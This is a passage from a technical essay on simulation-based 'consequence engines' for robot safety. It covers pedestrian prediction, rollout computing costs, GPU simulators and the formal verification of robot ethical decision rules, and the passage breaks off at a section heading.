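p(all paths | observations) = (1/Z) × ψ × p(robot's path) × p(path 1) × … × p(path n)

The separate probabilities describe where each individual would tend to go alone. The factor ψ makes combinations unlikely if they bring two individuals too close together. For each pair at each moment, it includes a term 1 − α·exp(−d/2h²), where d is the distance between them, h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets its strength. Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The planner looks for the most probable combination, moves the robot one step along its path in that combination, and repeats the calculation with new measurements. A combination in which two people each move over slightly and the robot passes between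 them can now be more probable than one in which the robot keeps close to the wall.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months, they collected 488 runs of a robot crossing six metres of floor. At densities near one person per square metre, the planner that modelled both cooperation and people's likely destinations performed about as well as a human driving the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A purely reactive planner failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

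This is much stronger evidence than any experiment with proxy humans, because the diners were unscripted. However, they passed signs warning of a robot, and an operator stayed within a few metres of it, which probably affected their behaviour. People in the denser crowds could hardly see the robot's first body, so the team made it more noticeable by giving it the bulk of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

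The method makes the robot less safe in a way that the results only partly show. A robot that expects people to make room moves towards them before they have done so, and someone looking at a phone may not move. People then have to do some of the work of avoiding collisions, which the consequence engine was supposed to prevent. Even so, the alternative was worse in a dense crowd. A consequence engine could include such reactions in its rollouts, as the corridor engine did for robots by copying their obstacle avoidance. To do this for people, designers would first need a reaction model tested with people.

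### Straight lines against learned predictors

The Bristol engines extrapolated people's movement in straight lines. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) found that this simple method was hard to beat at the time. They used recordings of 1,950 pedestrians in five places. Each predictor received 3.2 seconds of a person's walk and forecast the next 4.8 seconds. The neural networks were trained on four places and tested on the fifth. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and actual positions at the end of the forecast.

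| Predictor | All five places | Hotel scene |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 0.83 m | 0.51 m |
| Neural network (RED) | 0.91 m | 0.94 m |
| Neural network with interactions (SR-LSTM) | 0.94 m | 0.74 m |
| Linear regression | 0.97 m | 0.81 m |
| Basic feed-forward network | 1.48 m | 3.12 m |
| Basic recurrent network (LSTM) | 2.08 m | 6.07 m |

The basic networks predicted poorly at the hotel because they had learned the walking directions common in the other four places. Most people in those places walked across the picture, while most people at the hotel walked up or down it. When Schöller and colleagues gave the feed-forward network relative movements and randomly rotated training paths, its error at the hotel fell from 3.12 metres to 0.55, still no better than the straight-line prediction.

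They also gave networks the true future positions of each person's twelve nearest neighbours, and the predictions did not improve. They concluded that interactions usually have little effect on where people walk. This does not necessarily contradict Trautman, because the two measured different things. An average over thousands of ordinary walks is a poor measure of the moments when people have to make room, which matter most for safety, and the test did not involve a robot trying to get through. An average error of 83 centimetres is also more than the width of a person, so a predicted near miss could be a collision.

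These networks are old, so their scores do not show how current predictors compare, but simple models are still in use. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) assumes constant velocity for pedestrians on straight paths and steady circular motion for those walking in circles. A constant-velocity model cannot pick up walking habits from one place that do not apply in another, but it also cannot predict that someone is about to turn.

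### Measuring confidence

A robot can keep a simple model and monitor how well it is working. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, assume that a person is more likely to choose actions that serve a presumed goal:

P(action) = e^(βQ(action)) / (sum of e^(βQ) over all possible actions)

Q is higher for actions that serve the goal better, such as a step that shortens the walk. The model predicts that the person will go almost straight to the goal if β is large, and that all directions are about equally likely if β is near zero. Economists and psychologists read β as a measure of how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues instead treat it as the robot's confidence in its model, and have the robot update it by Bayes' rule after each observed step.

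Suppose a step forward has Q = 0, a step sideways has Q = −1, and the robot initially considers β = 10 and β = 0.05 equally likely. One forward step raises the probability of β = 10, the confident setting, from 50% to 66%. One sideways step instead cuts it to about 0.01%. The robot therefore gains confidence slowly but loses it after a single unexpected step, which is safer than the reverse. The actual system tracked about ten values of β and gradually discounted old observations so that confidence could recover.

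The team recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter drone. When people walked straight to a known goal, the adaptive robot did about as well as robots with β fixed high or low. When people walked around a coffee spill unknown to the robot, it generally kept farther away from them than either fixed version and also arrived sooner. When they walked to an unknown goal, it kept a similar distance to the fixed versions and finished several seconds faster. The recorded people could not react to the drone, and the model assumes that people don't, so the method addresses hidden intentions but not responses to the robot. More recently, *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses specialised hardware to speed up this kind of inference.

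When the engine only restrains the robot, the robot can respond to low confidence by keeping farther away from people. This can bring back the freezing problem, but the cautious choice is obvious, which it isn't in a rescue. In the earlier example of the hole, a fall scored 10 and a collision 4. If the person will fall with probability p, and a collision would certainly prevent the fall, intervening lowers the expected danger only if 10p is greater than 4, which means p must be above 40%. The robot therefore needs a reliable estimate of p, which it can't get just from detecting that its model is predicting badly.

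### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a predictor's past errors into a margin with a known rate of failure. The designers collect n predictions, measure how far each was from the person's actual position, and sort the errors by size. They choose an acceptable miss rate δ and take as the margin q the error at place k in the list, where k is (n + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up. For the next error, s, the method guarantees

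P(s ≤ q) ≥ 1 − δ

With 99 recorded errors and δ = 0.05, k is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 1.5 metres, a circle of that radius around the next predicted position will contain the person at least 95% of the time. This holds if the new error is equally likely to take any place among the 100, because it then has a 95% chance of being among the smallest 95. To cover a whole rollout instead of one moment, the designers can use the largest error in each recorded walk.

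The guarantee holds for any predictor, though a bad one gets a larger circle. It depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the new case and the recorded ones could have come in any order without changing the probabilities. Errors recorded on a campus may not represent those in a hospital or a school. The robot can also break the assumption itself, because a new margin changes how it drives and therefore how people respond. Adaptive versions widen the margin after misses and narrow it after successes, which can keep the long-run miss rate near its target as conditions change. When people become harder to predict, though, the margin widens only after misses have occurred.

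The 95% is also an average over all encounters. If nine in ten people walk straight and the circle always contains them, it can miss half of the sudden turns and still reach 95%. To protect people in the rare cases, a designer has to calibrate on those cases separately, with far fewer examples, or assume the worst about people, as some safety filters do. Either choice tends to enlarge the region the robot must avoid, so the robot is more likely to freeze.

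### Harms that movement does not show

Even a perfect forecast of where everyone will walk would miss some harms. Dennis and Fisher argue that simulation is not an effective way to establish risks to free will and autonomy. They think simulating how information flows might be enough to identify privacy risks on social media, but probably not among a family and its health workers. Their example is a support robot in a smoker's home. People are entitled to smoke at home, so the robot might check that the owner knows the risks and then leave them alone. It has to find out what the owner understands and wants, which it can't learn by simulating their movements.

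Vanderelst and Winfield argue that simple models of people can be enough, because a model needs only to match the robot's complexity and field of work. Their examples are a shop robot that predicts when to approach a customer and a nursing robot that estimates a patient's comfort while lifting them.

This argument is persuasive for robots whose job limits what they can do to people. It is weaker on how predictable the people are, because a worker in a factory hall can still faint, panic or run after a colleague.

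Their own example of a patient who refuses medicine shows how a narrow field can help with autonomy. The robot accepts the refusal if both the benefit of the medicine and the harm of missing it are below set thresholds, using estimates from a health worker or a database. That could work well, but people decide in advance how much a refusal should count, and the robot applies their decision without simulating the patient's autonomy.

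## How does the computing cost grow?

The amount of movement a robot can simulate before each decision is the simulator's speed multiplied by the time between decisions. On the laptop that did the e-puck's computing, the Stage simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, and the engine began a new round of simulations every half-second. Winfield and colleagues could therefore simulate 300 seconds of movement per decision, which they divided into 30 actions of ten seconds each. They ignored the time needed to score the outcomes, which was negligible by comparison.

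If the simulated robot keeps to one action throughout each rollout, the engine finishes in time only if

actions × rollouts per action × horizon ≤ simulator speed × time between decisions.

The computation required grows in proportion to each factor on the left. Simulating 20 seconds ahead instead of 10 cuts the number of actions to 15. Deciding once a second instead of twice doubles the computation available for each decision, but the robot then acts for longer on old measurements.

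The e-puck's budget of thirty actions was too small to cover its whole arena. The points of its grid were 20 to 25 centimetres apart, and covering the arena at that spacing would take about 96 points, three times the budget. Winfield and colleagues therefore limited the grid to one square metre. A robot with more joints has many more possible actions. An arm with seven joints and only three settings for each has 3^7, or 2,187. The totals of 96 and 2,187, and the later figures that start from the e-puck's budget, are calculations, not published measurements.

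### Choosing again during the rollout

To simulate in full a robot that can change its action as it goes along, the engine has to follow every action with every other action, which produces a tree. Suppose the robot chooses again every two seconds among 30 actions. There are 30 branches after the first choice, 900 after the second and 27,000 after the third. With D choices in a row, the simulated time in seconds is

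2 × (30 + 30² + … + 30^D).

The table shows how long this takes at 600 times real time, and how long it would take with only five actions.

| Choices in a row | Look-ahead | Simulated time, 30 actions | Computing time, 30 actions | Computing time, 5 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 s | 60 s | 0.1 s | 0.02 s |
| 2 | 4 s | 1,860 s | 3 s | 0.1 s |
| 3 | 6 s | 56,000 s | 93 s | 0.5 s |
| 4 | 8 s | 1.7 million s | 47 minutes | 2.6 s |
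| 5 | 10 s | 50 million s | 23 hours | 13 s |

With 30 actions, the robot can simulate only one choice within the half-second budget. Each further choice needs about 30 times as much computing, so a simulator a thousand times faster would add only two, and the robot could simulate six seconds ahead instead of two. Proposing fewer actions helps much more. Going from 30 to five cuts the computing for the ten-second tree by a factor of about 6,400. A learned model might compute each step faster than a physics simulator, but its tree would grow in the same way.

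This growth is why Blum and colleagues followed only one branch per action. That can miss good plans that need a change of action. If someone is crossing the robot's path, the best plan may be to wait two seconds and then go, but no rollout contains that plan. The robot will often find it anyway, by stopping now and choosing again later. It is harder to correct the opposite mistake, where an action looks safe for ten seconds but then leaves the robot with no safe way to continue.

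### Rollouts for rare harms

So far each action has had one rollout, which shows one possible future. If people behave unpredictably, the engine has to simulate each action many times, varying their behaviour each time. The number of rollouts needed depends on how rare a harm the designers want to rule out.

If an action leads to harm with probability p in each independent rollout, the chance that n rollouts are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that harm is rarer than 1 in 1,000, the engine needs about 3,000 rollouts, all harmless, because that is when 0.999^n falls below 0.05. For 30 actions with a ten-second horizon, that comes to 900,000 simulated seconds, or 3,000 times the budget. The e-puck's laptop would need 25 minutes for each half-second decision.

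Even this standard is weak, because a robot with a 1 in 1,000 chance of hurting someone during each ten-second action would do so about once every three hours. Ruling out a risk of 1 in a million takes about three million rollouts per action.

The test is also less reliable when the robot tries many actions and chooses from those that pass. If all 30 actions had a risk of exactly 1 in 1,000, each would have a 5% chance of passing, but there would be a 79% chance that at least one passed for the robot to choose. To be 95% confident about all 30 at once, the engine needs about 6,400 harmless rollouts for each.

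Importance sampling can reduce the number of rollouts needed. The engine simulates dangerous behaviour, such as a sudden turn, more often than it really occurs, and gives those rollouts less weight to compensate. This works only if the designers know in advance which behaviour is dangerous. If the model never produces a sudden turn, no number of rollouts will show what happens when someone makes one.

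### Leaving out distant actions and robots

The corridor robot had 18 candidate actions, one for each point in a six-by-three grid. To save time, Blum and colleagues drew an attention area around the robot. The engine skipped actions with destinations outside this area and excluded any robots outside it from the rollouts. The real robot ran an average of 9.1 simulations per cycle. Even at the longest allowed horizon of 15 seconds, that is 137 simulated seconds per cycle, less than half the nominal budget.

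Blum and colleagues also used the attention area because predictions of distant encounters were too inaccurate to be useful. They made the area shorter behind the robot, imitating the vision of prey animals, and set its size by trial and error in simulation. The short rear side was reasonable in the corridor because the other robots drove at 60 to 80% of the smart robot's top speed. None could catch up from behind when the smart robot drove at full speed, but people can easily overtake a slow robot.

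The attention area also has to match the horizon. If a robot moves at 1 metre a second towards a person walking towards it at 1.4, the gap between them closes by 24 metres in ten seconds. If the area extends less than 24 metres ahead, a ten-second rollout can leave out someone the robot will meet before the rollout ends. The engine can include the person once they enter the area, but the robot then has less than ten seconds to react.

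### Proposing fewer actions

Vanderelst and Winfield's NAO humanoid had at most five alternatives, and only two (the tables) if the proxy human stood still. With the e-puck's simulator and half-second cycle, it could run 60 simulated seconds for each of five actions, enough for six rollouts per action instead of one.

Vanderelst and Winfield cite a psychological study to support considering only a few options. In that study, a model of human reasoning fitted best when people compared no more than two or three strategies. This is weak support for a safety system, because people may manage with few options by being good at thinking of the right ones, and the study doesn't show how to give a robot that skill.

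Bremner and colleagues expect that in most settings a robot won't be able to test a whole grid of actions, partly because of the computation required. Their planner therefore generates only three protective actions. It finds the earliest point on the person's predicted path that the robot can reach in time, then adds two evenly spaced points further along. This improves on using three fixed points, which can all be out of reach.

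All three proposals are places to stand, however, so the engine would never simulate shutting a door or calling out, even if that would protect the person better. Bremner and colleagues say that their rule doesn't generalise well and probably misses the best plans even in their own simple test. They suggest a statistical search that uses the results of earlier simulations to decide which plan to try next. Keeping the number of plans small also makes formal verification more practical, since their check took under a minute with two plans but about three days with three.

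### Looking too far ahead

Blum and colleagues warn that even with unlimited computing, extending the horizon as far as possible can paralyse the robot. The longer a rollout runs, the more likely it is that another robot comes too close at some point, so a robot that looked infinitely far ahead would almost certainly find danger in every action.

Suppose that another robot comes too close with a probability of 5% in each second of a rollout. Each action then has a 60% chance of keeping the robot clear for ten seconds, so about 18 of 30 actions pass. Over 60 seconds, only one or two pass. Over two minutes, if the actions' outcomes are independent, there is a 94% chance that none pass.

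Uncertainty about people causes the freezing robot problem, but this paralysis can occur even if every prediction is perfect, because the simulation follows only one branch to save computation. The simulated robot drives to its chosen point and stays there while others wander towards it, whereas the real robot would move out of their way. A faster computer could therefore have made the corridor robot worse if its designers had used the extra speed to simulate further ahead.

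Blum and colleagues set a separate horizon for each action, which could vary between 7.5 and 15 seconds. After a safe rollout, the engine lengthened that action's horizon by 50% in the next cycle. After a dangerous one, it shortened the horizon by 20% and immediately reran the simulation.

The engine detects a danger 11 seconds away with a horizon of 15 or 12 seconds, but misses it once the horizon is shortened to 9.6. The rule seems to require the engine to keep shortening the horizon until the action passes or the horizon reaches its minimum. If so, the engine treats this action as safe, and only a danger within the first 7.5 seconds can reliably rule out an action. That is long enough for an e-puck, which can travel 75 centimetres in that time, to steer around another e-puck, but too short for a rescue in which the robot must set off 12 seconds before the accident.

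They also mention discounting, in which the engine gives less weight to dangers further in the future. This avoids a sharp cut-off, but it can change which harm the robot prevents. In the example of the hole, a fall scores 10 and a low-speed collision 4. If each score shrinks by 20% per second of delay, a fall ten seconds away counts as 1.1 and a collision two seconds away as 2.6. A robot that minimised the discounted danger to the person would let them walk on towards the hole, and would intervene only if the collision came less than about four seconds before the fall.

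### Searching part of the tree

There are many compromises between simulating one branch per action and simulating the full tree. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) studies planners that have only a black-box simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns a randomly chosen next state and a reward.

Their algorithm, sparse sampling, tries each of k actions C times from the current state. It does the same from every resulting state, and so on for H steps. It then works backwards from the ends of the tree. At each state, it averages the C results for each action and keeps the value of the best action. The robot carries out the best first action and repeats the calculation from the state it reaches.

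With k actions, C samples of each and H steps, the computing time of sparse sampling grows as (kC)^H. It does not depend on the number of possible states, which helps a robot whose surroundings can be in infinitely many states. But it grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 30 actions, ten samples of each and five steps of two seconds, the e-puck's laptop would need about 260 years per decision. The guarantee of a nearly optimal choice also applies only to the model. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) notes that sparse sampling assumes the probabilities of the next states are known.

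Kearns and colleagues proved that exponential growth is unavoidable for a planner that must handle every possible world using only a black-box simulator. Their proof uses a tree with two actions at each of H steps and a reward at one randomly chosen end. For a robot, the path to that reward could be the one sequence of movements that saves somebody. Nothing along the way indicates where the reward is, so any planner needs on the order of 2^H simulator calls to find it.

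Robots rarely face a world that uninformative. If the robot almost reaches someone in time, a slightly earlier start will probably succeed, and a planner can use such hints. Monte Carlo tree search uses them by running more rollouts on branches that have done well so far. It is often much faster than sparse sampling in practice, but *Adaptive Information Belief Space Planning* (2022) points out that its worst case is far worse than exponential. This happens when the best outcome lies several steps down a branch that looks poor at first. For a robot, such a branch might begin with a step towards a hazard to block someone's way to it.

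A planner can also merge branches that reach the same state. Kearns and colleagues note that if only N states can be reached, merging limits the tree to N states per step, so the tree grows linearly with the horizon. But on an open floor, two rollouts almost never end in exactly the same state. Some safety filters use a grid of states instead, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the robot and its surroundings.

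In *Graph Sparse Sampling*, Lev-Yehudi and Indelman (2026) share states between branches without needing an exact match. At each time step, their planner draws one set of possible next states and uses the whole set to evaluate every action. It weights each state by how likely the action is to lead there, relative to how likely the planner was to draw it. They prove that, for a given accuracy, the number of simulator calls needs to grow only as the fifth power of the horizon, apart from slower-growing factors. Doubling the horizon then multiplies the calls by about 32, which is steep but much slower than exponential growth.

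The new result is consistent with the earlier proof because it requires different actions to have overlapping outcomes. In the tree with one hidden reward, each sequence of actions leads to its own state, so the sequences have no outcomes to share. A rare accident may cause a similar difficulty for a robot, since the shared set may contain few or no states near it.

Lev-Yehudi and Indelman tested the planner on simulated control problems that involved no people. On a spacecraft landing task, it planned 12 steps ahead in at most about a tenth of a second. On a two-jointed arm in a full physics simulator, it took between 0.4 and 5.7 seconds per decision, so it would still be too slow for most consequence engines to use in a half-second cycle.

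Sampling-based predictive control draws random sequences of actions instead of searching a tree. It simulates each sequence once and scores it. In a common version, MPPI (model predictive path integral control), the next plan is an average of all the sequences, with much more weight on those with the best scores. The robot carries out the first part of the plan, then samples again. The amount of computation is proportional to the number of sequences times the horizon, so it again grows linearly with the horizon.

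A random sample may contain no safe sequence. If 1% of all sequences are safe, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. That is ten times the e-puck's budget, but far less than the 24 million complete sequences in the tree. It is also a tenth of the 3,000 rollouts needed to show that one action has a risk below 1 in 1,000, so finding a plan that looks safe can take far fewer rollouts than showing that it is safe. Averaging good sequences can also produce an unsafe plan. If half of them pass a person on the left and half on the right, their average can go straight into the person, so the engine should simulate the averaged plan before using it.

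### What faster hardware can relieve

Rollouts of different actions don't depend on each other, so an engine can run them at the same time. Blum and colleagues built their simulator as a network server so that designers could add more machines. In principle, 3,000 laptops like theirs could run the 1 in 1,000 test for all 30 actions within half a second, if the network added no delay. Graphics processors (GPUs) are a more compact option, because one chip can simulate thousands of worlds at once.

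The most detailed recent figures come from simulators for training robots. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a benchmark for humanoid control, measured the speed of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. On an ordinary processor, the MuJoCo physics simulator computed 1,957 to 14,263 steps a second, depending on how many copies of the robot ran in parallel. Each step covered a fiftieth of a second, so the simulation ran at 39 to 285 times real time. This is slower than the e-puck simulation of 2014 because a walking humanoid is much harder to simulate than a two-wheeled robot on a flat floor. At these speeds, the simulator can complete between two and 14 ten-second rollouts in half a second.

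On a GPU, with special settings and very simple collision shapes, an older model of the same humanoid reached 340,000 steps a second. If its steps were equally long, it could run 340 ten-second rollouts in half a second, or 11 for each of 30 actions. The 1 in 1,000 test would still take over two minutes, compared with nearly an hour at the processor's best speed.

The speed of a driving simulator depends heavily on how detailed its model is. *SceneFactory* (2026) cites the simulator GPUDrive, which uses a simple formula for how a vehicle steers and advances 2.3 million vehicles by one step each second. SceneFactory itself models the physics of each vehicle. The physics alone takes 54 milliseconds per step for 1,024 vehicles in 64 scenes, so only nine steps fit into half a second.

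These rates are totals across all the simulated worlds, but a robot also needs each rollout to finish before its deadline. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, reports 150,000 steps a second for a robotic hand on one GPU. The simulator ran 16,384 worlds at once, so each advanced by about nine steps a second. If a second of movement takes at least 20 steps, a ten-second rollout takes more than 20 seconds. Running fewer worlds would speed up each one but lower the total. NVIDIA and Google DeepMind's *MuJoCo Warp (MJWarp)* documentation describes their GPU version as built for a high total number of steps, and says that ordinary MuJoCo is probably more useful for real-time control.

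Parallel hardware therefore helps most with covering more actions, more samples of human behaviour and more branches. It can't compute the tenth second of a rollout before the ninth, so a humanoid's physics engine running at 39 times real time could look no more than 20 seconds ahead in half a second, even with unlimited processors. In a full tree, the number of branches grows exponentially with depth, so every extra choice among 30 actions still needs about 30 times as many processors. *Kamino* (2026), a paper on a GPU simulator for complex mechanisms, found that one GPU's total speed stopped rising once it ran a few thousand worlds in parallel.

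Published speeds are also hard to compare. *Isaac Lab* (2025), for example, includes learning time in its speed measurements, and notes that the speed of a single processor core can limit the result even when a GPU does most of the computation. A robot that used the simulator only for prediction would avoid this learning time, but it would have to load new measurements and read out results twice a second.

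Running worlds in parallel can also affect the predictions. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven GPU simulators on a ball that rolls down a slope into a stack of cubes. Results differed significantly between repeated runs, and between parallel worlds in one run, despite identical starting conditions. Such differences could make a robot dither between two actions with nearly the same score, as the e-puck did. Vanderelst and Winfield guarded against noise in the scores by letting their engine impose an action only if its score was at least 0.2 higher than the next best.

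Designers can't use this numerical variation in place of simulated human behaviour, because it is unrelated to what people are likely to do. MuJoCo Warp can also fail in crowded scenes, because it reserves a fixed amount of memory for contacts between objects. If a scene produces more contacts than that memory can hold, the results are undefined. The software records the overflow, so a consequence engine should check that record before it uses a rollout that ends in a pile-up.

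## What does formal verification of such a controller prove?

Model checking covers every situation in a finite model, whereas a laboratory trial covers only those the experimenters set up. It can therefore show that a controller never makes a certain kind of mistake in that model. The checker runs the controller's program, and whenever an input could take several values, it follows one of them to the end, then backtracks and tries the next. It tests a property expressed in logic along every path and, if the property fails, returns the path on which it failed.

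In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis gives the example of a robot with two rules: stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and follow the path if it believes there is a path. Each belief can be true or false, so there are four cases. The property to check is that the robot tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. If the programmer has given the path rule priority, the property fails when the robot believes there is both an obstacle and a path. Dennis describes wrong priorities between simultaneous events as typical of the errors that the method finds.

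The original consequence engine did not suit this kind of search because its Python code mixed the ethical rules with the rest of the action selection. Numerical scores can also take so many values that the search becomes enormous or infinite. Dennis and colleagues therefore rewrote the engine in Java for AJPF, a model checker for programs that make decisions using explicit beliefs and goals.

### Checking the priority filter

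Their engine receives a list of actions with predicted outcomes, a table that gives each outcome a severity, and an order of priority that puts humans before robots. It filters the actions for humans first and then for robots. At each stage, if A is the set of actions still in play and S(a) is the total severity of action a for the group in question, the engine keeps every action a in A for which

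S(a) ≤ S(a′) for all a′ in A.

The robot's ordinary controller then picks the remaining action that brings it closest to its goal.

To check the filter alone, Dennis and colleagues replaced the world with a test environment that offered four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four predictions: a human falls into the hole, the robot falls into the hole, a human is in a collision, and the robot is in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for one action and 16^4, or 65,536, for all four, and the checker explored them all. It proved that the engine selects an action predicted to let a human fall only if every alternative is also predicted to let a human fall. It also proved that the engine selects an action predicted to put the robot in the hole only if every alternative is predicted to put a human or the robot in the hole, or to involve a human in a collision.

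The property about the robot's own fall is useful because the two-branch rule of 2014 could send the robot into the hole when other actions would have kept everybody safe. A model checker would have returned that case as a counterexample. The fault is easy to overlook even though the rule is only a few lines long, so even very short decision code is worth checking.

However, the guarantee about humans does not cover actions that cause the same kind of harm to several people. The filter adds up severities over all the humans present. If a collision scores 4 and a fall scores 10, as in the original thought experiment, low-speed collisions with three people total 12. The engine would then let one person fall to avoid bumping into three, even though an alternative without a fall was available. The check did not cover this case because the test environment attached each kind of outcome to an action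 at most once. Some designers might accept the trade-off, but they would not learn about it from the proof.

### The humans who still fell

Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine in a simulated five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. The robot and two humans started in a column along one side. At each step, the robot could move to any square in a straight line, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

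The checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that no human ever fell, because in this world one sometimes did. When the hole lay between the robot and a human, the robot could not reach the human without falling in first. Dennis and colleagues instead proved that if the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that this human has fallen.

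They then exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. In the model, the first human never fell, and the second fell with a probability of 0.71875. The table compares these results with the trials in which a real e-puck tried to save two proxy humans.

| Result | Grid model | 33 physical runs |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 28% | 9% |
| One safe | 72% | 48% |
| Neither safe | 0% | 42% |

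The difference arises mainly because the grid was much cruder. In the grid, the robot could cross the arena in one step, so it arrived in time whenever its way was clear. It could not turn back halfway, so it could not dither as the real robot did. The humans in the grid also moved or waited at random, while the physical proxies drove steadily towards the hole.

The second human fared badly because of the robot's first move. The robot always went to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal, and from there the hole could block its way to the second human. Dennis and colleagues note that the result would have changed if the robot had chosen at random among equally good squares. The figure of 0.71875 is exact, but it reflects how the robot broke ties in a toy world and could not have predicted the physical trials.

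Moving to the far corner also shows how an action can look safe but leave only bad options at the next step, a limit that they acknowledge. The proof about the filter held throughout. Each time the second human fell, the engine had chosen correctly from a list that no longer included any action that could save that person.

### Two tasks, three tasks and five

Bremner and colleagues wrote the decision module of their NAO humanoid in a restricted style of Python and built a tool that automatically translates it into a model for AJPF. The earlier study had needed a rewrite by hand, which could have introduced differences from the program on the robot. AJPF still checked a model of the Python code, and the team recommends developing a checker that works on the code directly.

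The module compares possible tasks in pairs, and here most tasks are places to walk to. It selects the task that keeps the human farther from danger. If the tasks are equal on that measure, it selects the one that better follows the human's order, and after that the one that keeps the robot safer. Two tasks count as equal on a measure if both are good enough. The module breaks any remaining tie by selecting the shorter walk or the longer waiting time, depending on whether the human is close to danger.

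For the proof, Bremner and colleagues left out the simulator and had the checker try every possible result of these comparisons. Each pair of tasks has three possible results on each of the three main measures (the first task is better, the second is better, or neither is) and two each on walking distance and waiting time, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations. The human may or may not be close to danger, which doubles the number to 216. Three tasks form three pairs, so the number rises to 2 × 108^3, or about 2.5 million. These counts are upper limits calculated from the published set-up, while the states and times in the table are Bremner and colleagues' measurements. A state is one distinct configuration of the program.

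| Tasks compared | Input combinations, at most | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 216 | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| 3 | 2,519,424 | unknown | abandoned after a week |
| 3, with ordering assumptions | 493,848 | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |
| 5 | 4.3 × 10^20 | not attempted | not attempted |

This growth is called state explosion. Bremner and colleagues reduced it by assuming that the comparisons were consistent, so that if task 1 is better than task 2 and task 2 is better than task 3, then task 1 is better than task 3. The unrestricted environment allowed circular preferences, in which each task is better than one task and worse than another. The module then finds no best task and selects nothing, so the checker quickly refuted the property that the robot always selects some task. With the consistency assumptions, the checker proved that property too.

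These assumptions are safe because the measures are distances and times, and an ordering of numbers cannot be circular. Bremner and colleagues also assume that no two tasks ever have exactly the same value. If two tasks tied on every measure, the published rule would pick neither, so a programmer should add a tie-break.

The robot compared five tasks in its rescue trials, but the proof covers at most three. This gap matters less than it appears from the last row of the table, because the module selects a task only if it beats every other task in a pairwise comparison. A short argument on paper therefore extends the three laws to any number of tasks. That argument covers the selection rule but not the program that implements it, so neither the argument nor the proof would reveal a programming error that appears only with four or more tasks.

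A proof also depends on whether the property has been written as intended. Bremner and colleagues explain in words that their third property requires the robot to accept more danger to itself only to obey an order or protect the human. The printed formula swaps the symbols for the human's danger and the robot's danger, probably because of a typesetting error. A correct module would also satisfy the printed version, but only because the formula's condition, that a rejected task was better for the human, would never be met. The check would therefore not test how the robot protects itself.

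### Acting for the right reasons

The method behind both studies comes from Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*. An engineer would ideally prove

□ ¬bad,

which means that at every moment nothing bad happens. They replace this with

□ B ¬bad,

which means that at every moment the robot believes nothing bad is happening. The change makes the proof feasible, because the robot has a finite set of beliefs while the physical world has endlessly many states. They state the price clearly: the guarantees are "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects".

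For a consequence engine, the beliefs are the simulator's predictions. The robot satisfies every property in both studies even if the simulator wrongly predicts that a person will fall and the robot runs into them to prevent it, or if the simulator fails to predict a real fall and the robot drives on.

Bremner and colleagues defend the approach by arguing that although nobody can show that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, engineers can show that "its actions are taken for the right reasons". Dennis, Fisher and colleagues add that the method helps determine whether the robot would make the same decision as a human operator given the same information. This defence is sound but limited. After an accident, investigators with the proof and a log of the robot's predictions can largely rule out the decision rules and look at the sensors, the simulator or the list of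 options. Bremner and colleagues built such a log into their robot.

Acting for good reasons also requires taking care over what one believes. A driver who brakes for everyone visible through a filthy windscreen acts correctly on the available information but is still to blame for not cleaning the windscreen. In these robots, the decision rules fit on a page, while the predictions depend on tracking, physics and guesses about people. The proof covers the decision rules, which were the easiest part to get right. It is worth doing because it catches real faults and takes little computation when there are few options, but it gives little indication of how often people will be hurt.

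Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, objects that model checking of this kind assumes a single context that the designers have foreseen, and that only one plan could apply. The objection about plans seems mistaken, because these studies check choices between several plans. The objection about context is stronger, because a checker can try every combination of the predicates a designer has listed but cannot add one for a hazard nobody thought of. Nallur also complains that the numerical scores in the earlier NAO robot were fragile, since one typing error could reverse its priorities. Model checking is a good remedy for that.

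The rules can be wrong even if the robot follows them perfectly. Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* a smart home that would not evacuate people from a fire in the dark. They had programmed it with the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. Having the lights on scored −1 because it used electricity, and people's safety scored +10. People needed the lights to find their way out, so the system treated the lights as a bad means to a good end and ruled out the evacuation.

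Every line of that model looks reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher think that many people asked to approve it would have missed the problem. They recommend checking the general rule and also specific scenarios, such as whether the house evacuates in every fire, by day or night. The scenario checks add a judgement about the right result that is independent of the rule being tested. Dennis and Fisher say that the NAO proof did not establish whether the robot's priorities matched the values of the people affected.

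### Monitoring the assumptions

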